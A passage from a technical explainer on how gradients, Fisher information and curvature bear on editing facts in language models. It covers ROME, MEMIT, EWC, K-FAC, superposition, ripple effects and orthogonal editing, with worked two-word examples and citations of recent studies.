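However, finding "Paris" in these gradients is little evidence of what the model predicted, because the researchers supplied "Paris" as the target. By the formula for the error, the target's vector always appears with a weight of $p-1$. The model's prediction is at the other end of the ranking, where "Barcelona" would appear in the example above. On ordinary text, the error signal likewise contains the word the text used minus the words the model predicted.

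A gradient can be more informative about the model when the target is the model's own answer. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", which the model completed with "Florence". They then ran a backward pass with "Florence" as the target. In the attention head with the largest gradient map, out of 1,200 heads, training would strengthen the influence of "Italy" and weaken that of "France". This suggests which earlier word matters for the answer, though it shows how training would change the head, not what the head did. Katz and Wolf also ranked heads by the size of these maps. To test the ranking, they switched off all the heads and restored them in that order. They report that the ranking was competitive with one based on causal tests.

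Other researchers have also used backward passes to read hidden states. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which estimates how changes in each layer's hidden state affect the final hidden state, and uses that estimate to translate the layer's state before decoding it. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed the words "secretly" and "trick". The same paper cites evidence that the plain logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. *Backward Lens* uses the plain logit lens, which is a reason to be cautious about its results.

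### Surprise is not knowledge

A model with only two words in its vocabulary makes the main difficulty easy to see. Suppose the words are "Paris" and "London", and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "Paris". Its log-odds are $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the text says "Paris" and 0 if it says "London". When the text says "Paris" and the model gives it 0.99, the size of the error is 0.01. At 0.6 it is 0.4. The gradient is 40 times larger for the answer that the model knows less well.

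Adding up many texts makes this worse. Suppose the corpus says "Paris" 60% of the time and the model gives it 0.6. The error is −0.4 in 60% of cases and +0.6 in the other 40%, so the sum is zero. The squares do not cancel, and their mean is $0.6\times0.16 + 0.4\times0.36 = 0.24$. In general, if a share $q$ of the texts say "Paris", then

$$\text{mean error} = p-q, \qquad \text{mean squared error} = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

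| Model's probability of "Paris" | Share of texts with "Paris" | Mean error | Mean squared error | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

The mean error is zero whenever the model's predictions match the corpus, whether the model is almost certain or close to guessing. The summed gradient therefore shows what the model has yet to learn from the text. O-Edit computes its protected directions from such a sum.

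If training had fully minimised the loss on a corpus, the summed gradient over that corpus would be zero for every weight and would contain no information about any fact. But *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Wikipedia is also only part of the models' training text, so its summed gradient reflects both unfinished learning and differences between Wikipedia and the rest of that text. If "Paris" makes up 60% of cases in the training text and 80% in Wikipedia, a model that matches its training text perfectly still has a mean error of −0.2 on Wikipedia.

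Two texts with opposite error signals cancel in $\sum_t\delta_t k_t^T$ only if their keys also point the same way. If the keys are orthogonal, both terms remain, so a sum over a varied corpus can have many directions left in it. Each of those directions still comes from errors that did not cancel.

A large gradient sometimes accompanies a definite belief. In the last row of the table, the model is almost certain of "London" while every text has "Paris", and the mean error is close to its maximum. In a full vocabulary, though, the probability of "Paris" could be equally low because the model is guessing among a thousand cities. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to look at the positive errors, since a model that is almost certain of "London" has one large positive error and a model that is guessing has many small ones.

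Mistakes in a text can dominate its gradients in the same way. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained a small network to sort 512 points into two classes after flipping some of the labels. With 5% of labels flipped, the mislabelled points contributed 78% of the total squared gradient, because the network had mostly learned the correct rule and assigned low probability to the wrong labels. On ordinary text, misprints and arbitrary details such as surnames could have a similar effect, though a language model has far more capacity to memorise exceptions.

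The gradient on a single weight is also weak evidence that the model relies on that weight. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) set small groups of weights to zero in three models. Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme values of weight times gradient brought Llama 3.2 3B's scores on most of their tests close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone did much less damage, and in the examples they inspected the models still gave correct answers.

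This makes sense as a first approximation, because setting a weight $w_i$ to zero changes it by $-w_i$, which changes the loss by about $-w_i g_i$, so a large gradient on a tiny weight hardly matters. But although the product identifies important weights, it doesn't correctly predict the effect of removing them. The approximation implies that removing some of the chosen weights should lower the loss, yet removing those broke the models too.

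### Squared gradients and curvature

The last column of the table, $p(1-p)$, is the curvature of the loss with respect to the log-odds. It is the derivative of the error $p-y$ and doesn't depend on which word the text uses. Curvature measures how sensitive the prediction is to the log-odds. At $p=0.6$, a small increase in the log-odds raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.24 times that increase, while at $p=0.99$ the factor is only 0.0099. When the model's probabilities match the corpus, curvature also equals the mean squared error, so squared gradients can show where predictions are sensitive even if the summed gradient is zero.

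For a whole network, a small weight change $\Delta$ changes the loss by approximately

$$g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^T H\,\Delta .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An edit orthogonal to the gradient makes the first term zero but can still do damage through the second. If the corpus and the model agree on 0.6, the summed gradient is zero, so every edit is orthogonal to it, including one that changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "London".

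The Hessian of a large model is expensive to compute and difficult to use directly, so researchers work with related matrices. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,g_{x,y}\,g_{x,y}^T\,\big], \qquad g_{x,y} = \nabla_w\log p(y\mid x).$$

The outer average runs over contexts $x$ from a sample of text, and the inner average runs over next words $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions rather than from the text. If the next word in a Wikipedia passage is "Paris" but the model is almost certain of "London", the Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the model's preference for "London" is to changes in its weights. The Fisher matrix is therefore better suited than the summed gradient to protecting what a model believes, whether or not the belief is true.

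The matrix $F$ also measures how much a small weight change $\Delta$ alters the model's outputs. When we draw next words from the original model and score them with the changed model, the average rise in loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is about $\tfrac12\Delta^TF\Delta$ for a small change. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the corresponding formula for small changes to hidden states. In 99 measurements on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000. This is good evidence that the formula works for small changes, but the test did not cover changes to weights or changes as large as a typical edit.

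The Gauss–Newton matrix comes from the Hessian instead. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's scores $z$ with respect to its weights, and $H_z$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Then

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^T H_z J\big], \qquad H = G + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j (p_j-y_j)\,\nabla_w^2 z_j\Big].$$

The extra term in the Hessian comes from the curvature of the scores as the weights change. It is zero if the scores are linear in the weights, or if the errors average to zero in every context.

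For a language model's usual loss, the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices are identical. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores is $H_z = \mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T$. This equals the average of $(p-y)(p-y)^T$ when $y$ is a vector with a 1 for a token drawn from the model and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $J^T$ on the left and $J$ on the right turns the first expression into the Gauss–Newton matrix and the second into the Fisher. With a vocabulary of two words, both matrices are $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of the log-odds gradient with itself, where $p$ is now the probability of one of the words.

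Researchers often replace the words drawn from the model with the words that actually appear in the text. This gives the empirical Fisher, which can be very different from the true Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature, and that the conditions under which it would are unlikely in practice. The table shows why. If every text says "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the empirical value is 0.98, about 100 times the curvature. If the model gives it 0.99, the empirical value is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the curvature.

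### Protecting weights by their curvature

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they are trained on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), published in a journal in 2017, introduced a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The method came from James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind, and it is the origin of protecting weights in proportion to their Fisher information. After a network has learned the old task, EWC estimates the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix and adds a penalty to the new loss:

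$$L_{\text{EWC}}(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(w_i-\hat w_i)^2 .$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Weights that strongly affect the old predictions become hard to move, while the others remain free to change. Using only the diagonal keeps the calculation tractable, but it ignores combinations of weights. Two weights might each be important, yet changing both together could be harmless if the changes offset each other.

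The original paper did not describe in detail how to compute $F$, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the versions in use. The gradients need to be squared before they are added. But two popular software libraries add or average the gradients of a whole batch first and then square the result, which lets opposite pulls cancel. For random batches of $b$ texts in the two-word example, the square of the average error has an expected value of

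$$(p-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{b}.$$

If the model matches the corpus at 0.6 and a batch holds 128 texts, this is about 0.002 instead of 0.24. The shortcut shrinks the term that measures sensitivity but not the one that measures what is left to learn. As the batch grows, the result approaches the square of the averaged gradient. The formula also shows that a gradient summed over a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, and that part of what remains is due to chance. If the model fits the corpus, this part tends to be larger in the directions where its predictions are sensitive.

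Van de Ven measured the consequences on small image networks that learned five tasks in a row. On the harder dataset, CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical version, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 69.5% without any protection. An exact calculation on just 500 examples per task gave 84.6%. The differences between versions were real but small compared with the benefit of any protection. The best value of $\lambda$ also varied widely, so a setting from one study may not work in another.

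### K-FAC

The full Fisher matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which comes to about 100 trillion entries for the single matrix $W$ in GPT-2 XL. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids storing them. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses, including shrinking models, merging them and tracing an output back to its training data.

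The method follows from the form of the gradient. At one token, the gradient for weight $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i k_j$. The Fisher entry for the pair $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ab}$ is therefore the average of a product of four numbers, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i k_j\,\delta_a k_b] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[k_j k_b]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_a].$$

In matrix form this is $F_W \approx C\otimes S$, with

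$$C = \mathbb{E}[kk^T], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^T].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the true Fisher, the error signals in $S$ must come from next words drawn from the model. The two factors for $W$ in GPT-2 XL have 6,400² and 1,600² entries, about 44 million in total.

The factor $C$ is the same key covariance that ROME and MEMIT use. K-FAC adds $S$, which records the output directions to which the model's predictions are sensitive. For a rank-one change $\Delta = ab^T$, the estimated cost is

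$$\tfrac12\,(b^TCb)\,(a^TSa).$$

The change does little harm to the model if it responds to keys that rarely occur or writes in a direction that hardly affects later predictions. ROME accounts for only the keys.

Because K-FAC splits the average, it does not record which errors go with which keys. Suppose a layer receives only two keys, one for the Space Needle and one for Messi, equally often. The keys are orthogonal and have length one. With the Space Needle key, only the "city" part of the layer's output affects the predictions, and with the Messi key, only the "team" part does. These two parts are also orthogonal, and each error signal has length one.

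Changing the city part for the Space Needle key then has an average squared effect of 1/2, while changing it for the Messi key has none. K-FAC gives both a value of 1/4, because it uses only how often each key occurs and how often each part of the output matters, which is half the time in every case. Since K-FAC records common inputs and sensitive outputs separately, it doesn't capture the link between a particular key and a particular output that makes up a fact.

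### Confident beliefs can look safe to change

Curvature has its own problem with facts that a model knows well. In the two-word example, the curvature is only 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.24 at 0.6. The low value correctly describes small changes, which barely affect a confident prediction, but it can be badly wrong for large ones.

Suppose an edit to another fact lowers the log-odds of "Paris" by some amount while the text still says "Paris". The predicted rise in loss in the table below uses both the gradient and the curvature at the starting point:

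| Fall in log-odds | Probability of "Paris" afterwards | Predicted rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

For a fall of 5 in log-odds, the gradient contributes $0.01\times5 = 0.05$ and the curvature $\tfrac12\times0.0099\times25 \approx 0.12$. Together they predict a rise of 0.17 in the loss, but the true rise is 0.91, and the model now prefers "London". The belief looked safe because the calculation used only the slope and curvature at the starting point, where the loss is nearly flat, and the loss gets steeper further away. The approximation can also overestimate the rise. Starting from a probability of 0.6, it predicts a rise of 5.0 for the same fall, and the true rise is 4.1.

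The empirical Fisher makes confident facts look even less important. If the text contains "Paris" and the model gives it probability $1-\varepsilon$, the fact contributes $\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.0001 when the probability is 0.99. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies this as a major reason for EWC's poor results in image classification. The network is usually confident about the old task by the time EWC calculates its penalty, so the weights behind its best answers get little protection.

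Their remedy is to reverse the sign of every score when calculating the importance of the weights. In the two-word example, this turns 0.99 into 0.01, so the fact contributes 0.98. A fact at 0.6 contributes 0.36. Importance then grows with confidence, as it should when the aim is to protect what a model knows. Liu and Chang report large improvements over ordinary EWC. In Wiest's comparison, however, reversing the scores did better than EWC on an image segmentation task but worse on ImageNet-R, an image classification set (56.9% against 59.8%).

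Wiest instead divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its error at the output. Every example in the two-word model then counts as 1, however confident the prediction, except that a small constant in the denominator reduces the weight of examples with almost no error. On ImageNet-R, this raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On TRACE, a set of language tasks, the two methods performed about equally well with a 3-billion-weight model. With this correction, the method no longer distinguishes known facts from guesses, since a prediction at 0.5 counts as much as one at 0.99.

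Another option is to recalculate the curvature as the weights change. In the example, it rises from 0.0099 to 0.065 by the time the probability of "Paris" has fallen to 0.93, when the model still strongly prefers that answer. An editor who took small steps and checked the curvature after each one would therefore have some warning. Wiest mentions refreshing the stored importance as a possible extension of EWC but notes that it may require access to the old data. When the old data is generic text, the editor can keep a copy, and the extra computation is mainly more backward passes.

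## How does an edit to one fact disturb another?

An edit to one fact changes weights that other facts also use. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on another fact $j$, and $\Delta$ is the edit, then for a small edit

$$\text{change in loss on fact } j \;\approx\; g_j\cdot\Delta .$$

Under this first-order rule, a positive result means that the edit makes the model's answer on fact $j$ less probable, and zero means that the edit leaves that probability unchanged, to a first approximation.

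When the edit is a plain training step on fact $i$, $\Delta = -\eta\,g_i$, and the loss on fact $j$ changes by about $-\eta\,(g_i\cdot g_j)$. For one token and one feed-forward matrix, each gradient is an error signal times a key, so the inner product splits in two:

$$g_i\cdot g_j = (\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)\,(k_i\cdot k_j).$$

Training on one fact affects another only if both their keys and their error signals overlap. With longer prompts, the effect is the key overlap times the error-signal overlap, summed over all pairs of tokens, one from each prompt.

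The size of the error also matters. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* studied 1,320 texts and found that the probability of a text's key words before training predicts how much the text later influences unrelated answers. This may be because, under the first-order rule, an improbable word produces a larger error and so a larger change to the weights.

### How much of a ROME edit reaches another key

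ROME adds the matrix $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ to the layer. When the layer later receives some other key $k_j$, its output shifts by

$$\Delta k_j = p_j\,(v_*-Wk_*), \qquad p_j = \frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k_j}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}.$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the desired and the current output for the edited fact. The edited key has $p=1$, so its output receives the whole shift. If another landmark's key has $p_j = 0.2$, its output moves by a fifth of the shift that puts the Space Needle in Paris.

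This formula is exact for the layer's output, because the layer is linear in its key, but the estimate of the effect on the model's answer is approximate. By the first-order rule, the loss on fact $j$ changes by about $p_j\,\delta_j\cdot(v_*-Wk_*)$, so a key can receive a large share of the edit without harm if the shift is in a direction that does not affect that answer.

Now take keys with two coordinates and an edit at $k_*=(1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, all directions are equally common, and the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each receive half of the edit. Suppose instead that the first direction is common in ordinary text and the second is rare, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Then $C^{-1}k_*=(\tfrac19,1)$ and the denominator is $\tfrac{10}{9}$:

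| Other key | Share with $C$ = identity | Share with $C$ = diag(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), common | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1), rare | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Using $C$ reduces the mean squared share from 2.5 to 0.9 over keys drawn from this text, as ROME's objective requires. But it also raises the squared share for the rare key from 0.25 to 0.81. Protecting keys that are frequent in the text can thus move the damage to rare knowledge, and a test on well-known facts would probably miss that damage.

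The share also depends on which of the two facts is edited. An edit at $(1,1)$ passes a tenth of its shift to $(1,0)$, but an edit at $(1,0)$ passes all of its shift to $(1,1)$. Editing one fact can therefore disturb a second only slightly, even when editing the second would disturb the first a lot.

### Superposition

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this coefficient and extended it to sequential editing. After $n$ edits, the output for an original fact $j$ has shifted by

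$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i,k_j)\,\big(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i\big),$$

where $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before edit $i$. The same sum applies to facts that the editor has already changed, except that only later edits count. The first edit suffers from all the others and the last from none.

Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing requires $p=0$ for every pair of facts, which means the keys must be orthogonal after whitening. Whitening rescales the keys by $C^{-1/2}$ so that every direction is equally common. In the example above, it turns $(1,1)$ into $(\tfrac13,1)$, which is 72 degrees from the common direction and 18 degrees from the rare one. A layer has no room for an orthogonal key for every fact, so networks store facts in directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which researchers call superposition.

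To measure superposition in practice, Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for all pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer had overlapping pairs. Most values were close to zero, and a few were large. Values were closer to zero in larger models. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between raw keys did not.

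Some pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had values above 0.95 in all three GPT-2 models and 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs overlap because the knowledge is related, since both men were native Russian speakers. By their account, an edit in this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J.

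A simpler explanation is that the editor takes its key from the last token of a name, and the names in each pair end alike, so they probably share that token. GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's vector. At that layer, two names with the same last token have exactly the same key, whatever the model has learned about them. ROME and MEMIT normally edit later layers, where the rest of the name can also affect the key.

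The trend with size also needs care, partly because random directions are closer to orthogonal in a larger space. For two random keys of equal length, $p$ is typically about 0.018 with the 3,072 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 and 0.008 with the 16,384 of GPT-J. Another reason is that Hu and colleagues measure the trend by kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to its spread. A model could have high kurtosis because a few pairs overlap strongly, and those are the pairs an editor has most reason to worry about.

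They call superposition the fundamental reason sequential editing fails and argue that interference accumulates linearly, which is true only if the shifts point the same way. With a typical $p$ of 0.02 and gaps of equal size, 1,000 aligned shifts add up to 20 times the gap of a single edit, while 1,000 shifts in random directions add up to about 0.6 times that gap. The derivation shows that overlap causes interference, but how fast the interference grows depends on the outputs as well as the keys.

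Later work is consistent with this explanation. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, attribute the accumulating noise to the model activating irrelevant knowledge and to conflicts within the knowledge it activates. The first cause concerns the shares $p$, and the second probably concerns the directions of the shifts. Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, made 500 edits to Llama 2 7B with MEMIT and kept only 20% of the entries in each update. This did not hurt performance, which declined more slowly over successive edits than with full updates. Much of an ordinary update therefore seems to add interference without helping the edit.

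### Changes that should happen

An edit to one fact should change some related facts, so a change elsewhere is not always damage. Suppose an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The model should then also say that the capital of his country is Damascus, but his date of birth should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further updates that an edit implies, and the test set RippleEdits to measure them. The best results on it came from a simple method that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The test set covers only a small fraction of possible ripple effects and leaves out, for example, those more than two steps away.

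Here, a ripple effect is a change that follows logically from the edit, and interference is a change that does not. Other researchers use "ripple effect" differently. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) counts any change in performance on facts other than the edited one. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, in *RippleBench*, use the term for side effects, such as when removing a model's knowledge of virology also affects what it knows about allergies.

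*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested single edits to GPT-J. For each edit request, taken from RippleEdits, the study listed facts that should change and facts that should not. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should change did so correctly, while 64.7% of the facts that should not change went from a right answer to a wrong one.

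ROME's neighbourhood score suggested far less damage, falling by less than three points after single CounterFact edits. The choice of facts probably explains much of the difference. CounterFact checks facts about other subjects, whereas Huang and colleagues include facts about the same subject, such as the nationality of a player whose team the edit changes. All facts about one subject have nearly the same key at the last token of the subject's name, so $p$ is close to 1 and each fact receives almost the whole shift. Whether the edit disturbs the player's nationality as well as his team then depends only on the shift's direction.

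An edit can have more ripple effects without causing more interference. GLAME, a method that uses a knowledge graph to spread an edit to related facts, had the highest rate of wanted changes (68.2%) and the lowest rate of unwanted ones (54.5%).

### Similar gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that gradients show in advance which related facts will change. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradient of the edited fact and that of a related fact:

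$$\text{GradSim}(i,j) = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

The cosine between two facts' gradients is 1 if training on either fact would push the weights in the same direction, and 0 if the two directions are orthogonal. For a single token and a single matrix, it equals the cosine between the keys times the cosine between the error signals.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and found a correlation of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well the edited models handled ripple effects. The first-order rule predicts this relationship for a training step on the edited fact, although ROME and MEMIT compute their edits differently. The evidence is only correlational, because Qin and colleagues did not change the similarity of two facts to see whether the ripple effects changed too.

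Qin and colleagues also looked at cases where ripple effects fail, including negated statements and questions in other languages. They report that GradSim is often very low in these cases. To first order, a training step on the edited fact would hardly change an answer whose gradient points in such a different direction. An edit made in English could therefore leave the same fact unchanged in another language.

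GradSim predicts interference less well than it predicts wanted changes. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on tests where the answer should stay the same. Huang and colleagues divided edits into three equal groups by gradient similarity and found that, for most methods, greater similarity went with more wanted changes but was less strongly linked to unwanted ones. The best predictor of unwanted change was how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved clustered together. Facts whose keys were closer to the edited fact's key were also disturbed more.

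In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared GradSim with a simpler measure, CLaRE, on facts that an edit should leave alone. CLaRE, which requires no gradients, is the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for two facts, taken at the last token of each subject's name in a middle layer. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one, applied five editing methods, and checked how well each measure ranked the pairs by how much the unedited fact changed. The rank correlations were between 0.31 and 0.69 for GradSim and between 0.70 and 0.92 for CLaRE.

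The formula for $p$ makes this result less surprising. One of the two measures of change was the shift in all of the model's output scores, whatever its direction. A fact whose hidden state is similar to the edited fact's has a similar key, so it receives a large share of the edit even if the two error signals are unrelated. GradSim is low in that case because it multiplies the similarity of the keys by the similarity of the error signals. It also leaves out the lengths of the edit and both gradients, which matter in the first-order rule. However, Baser and colleagues chose their pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations, so both similarity measures may do worse on pairs drawn at random.

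### Protecting too much

Suppose the model gives Washington as the capital of DiCaprio's country, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on that answer. After the edit the model should drop this answer, so the loss on it has to rise, which to first order requires $g\cdot\Delta>0$. If an editor makes $\Delta$ orthogonal to the gradients of all the model's current answers, this product is zero, and the edit leaves Washington in place along with the answers that should stay.

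The gradient doesn't show which beliefs follow from the edited fact. The old fact may be in the protected set too, since generic text about DiCaprio is likely to mention that he is American. Locality would not reveal the problem because it is measured on unrelated prompts, so an edit that changes one sentence but none of its consequences can still score 100%.

A bound from Huang and colleagues shows how much preserving a layer's output for one key exactly can limit an edit at another. The edit can act only through the part of the edited key that is orthogonal to the preserved key. If the two keys have a cosine of $d$, this multiplies the largest change that an update of limited size can make at the edited key by $\sqrt{1-d^2}$, which is 0.44 for $d=0.9$ and 0.14 for $d=0.99$. Two facts about one subject have nearly identical keys, and if the keys are exactly identical, the factor is zero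 and no edit is possible.

Protecting gradients restricts an edit less than protecting keys. Protecting the Space Needle's key preserves everything the layer stores about the tower, while protecting the gradient of its height blocks only changes in the output direction that affects the height. An edit can still change the tower's city to Paris if the city has its own output direction. An editor could in principle use gradients to protect some facts about a subject and leave others editable, but would need to know which ones to leave editable.

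The conflict is milder when the model derives a consequence instead of storing it separately. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained OLMo 7B on statements that placed 20 invented people in 20 cities, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model also became better at naming the language spoken in John Doe's city, which the training sentences did not mention. It had already learned that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, so an edit to where John Doe lives could lead to the right language without changing that fact.

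Feng and colleagues used the first-order rule to find where the model had stored the new facts. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they multiplied the change in its weights by the gradient of a score for the right answer to the implied question. A large product marks a component whose new weights help the model answer it. They found one site in the early layers, which helps with questions that start from the new fact, such as the one about John Doe's language, and one in the late layers, which helps with questions that end with it. For example, if the new fact links Tokyo to a person, a question of the second kind may name a landmark and ask for the person linked to its city. An edit confined to the early layers might well fail to help with such questions.

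Because the people were invented, the model had no earlier information about them to contradict the new facts. DiCaprio is a harder case because a model may have stored his country and native language separately, and changing one does not remove the other.

A model can also recall a fact without generalising from it in a given task. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such facts inert, and calls facts that support inferences beyond their own recall active. One of its tests trains a model to link Paris with "crab" and checks whether it then links Munich with "crab" too. Such generalisation was better predicted by how well a linear readout could recover the facts before training than by how well the model could recall them. Even a perfectly placed edit may therefore have fewer consequences than a person would infer from the same fact.

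### Which beliefs follow from an edit?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it is often impossible to say which beliefs should change after an edit, though the examples so far depend on knowing this. Editing is a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

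A new fact may not determine how other facts should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The edit does not determine what probability the model should then give to "American" for Obama. Even ordinary updates can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places.

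The Space Needle edit is also ambiguous, because it could mean that someone moved the tower to Paris or that it had always stood there. Workers would still have built it in Seattle in the first case, but in the second the history of Seattle's 1962 World's Fair would have to change. Hase and colleagues note that edit requests usually lack the context needed to settle such questions, including who made the claim and on what evidence. They also point out that the most drastic edits, such as one that makes the moon out of cheese, are the best test of whether a method can change deep beliefs, but nobody can list their consequences.

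Many consequences are matters of degree. If biologists discover a new species and the model learns that it is a vertebrate, the model should change its probability that the species is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Averaging people's estimates does not help if half say 10% and half say 90%, because nobody believes the average of 50%.

Some consequences of an edit are certain. If DiCaprio is a citizen only of Syria, the capital of his country is Damascus. The uncertainty is mainly about the many facts that are related to the edit but not strictly implied by it, and any measured rate of wanted or unwanted change depends on which of those facts the researchers decided should change. Many test edits add unnecessary difficulty by replacing a truth with a falsehood, because nobody can look up what else would then be true. After a real change, such as a new prime minister,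 people can often check the consequences.

Hase and colleagues built a test in which the right answers are known. They generated sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added rules that made some properties depend on others. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture was likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model gave the exact probability that every related statement should have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so badly chosen test questions cannot fully explain its failures to update related beliefs.

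In a Bayesian account, how an agent should respond to new evidence depends on what it already believes, so two models with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same edit. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend using prompts or probes to find a model's relevant beliefs before treating a surprising conclusion as an error. By this standard, no single list of which facts should change after an edit is right for every model.

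## What happened when edits were kept orthogonal to generic-text gradients?

O-Edit, which Cai and Cao published in October 2024, is a method for editing a model many times in sequence. Each new edit's direction should be orthogonal to the directions of all earlier edits and to those of the model's implicit knowledge, which Cai and Cao estimate from gradients on Wikipedia. After 1,500 edits, models edited with O-Edit did far better than those edited with plain MEMIT. However, most of the improvement came from making the edits orthogonal to one another, and the Wikipedia gradients added little.

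### Ancestors in continual learning

Both conditions come from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on several tasks in turn without losing the earlier ones. EWC makes important weights harder to move. Orthogonal gradient descent, which Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2019, rules out certain directions altogether. As Cai and Cao describe it, the method stores the gradient of the network's output for each example of the old task. From these it builds orthogonal directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of length one, and it removes them from every gradient $g$ of the new task:

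$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i (g\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

A small step along $-\tilde g$ hardly changes the old outputs. It still helps with the new task, because $g\cdot\tilde g = \|\tilde g\|^2$, which is positive unless $g$ lies entirely in the span of the stored directions.

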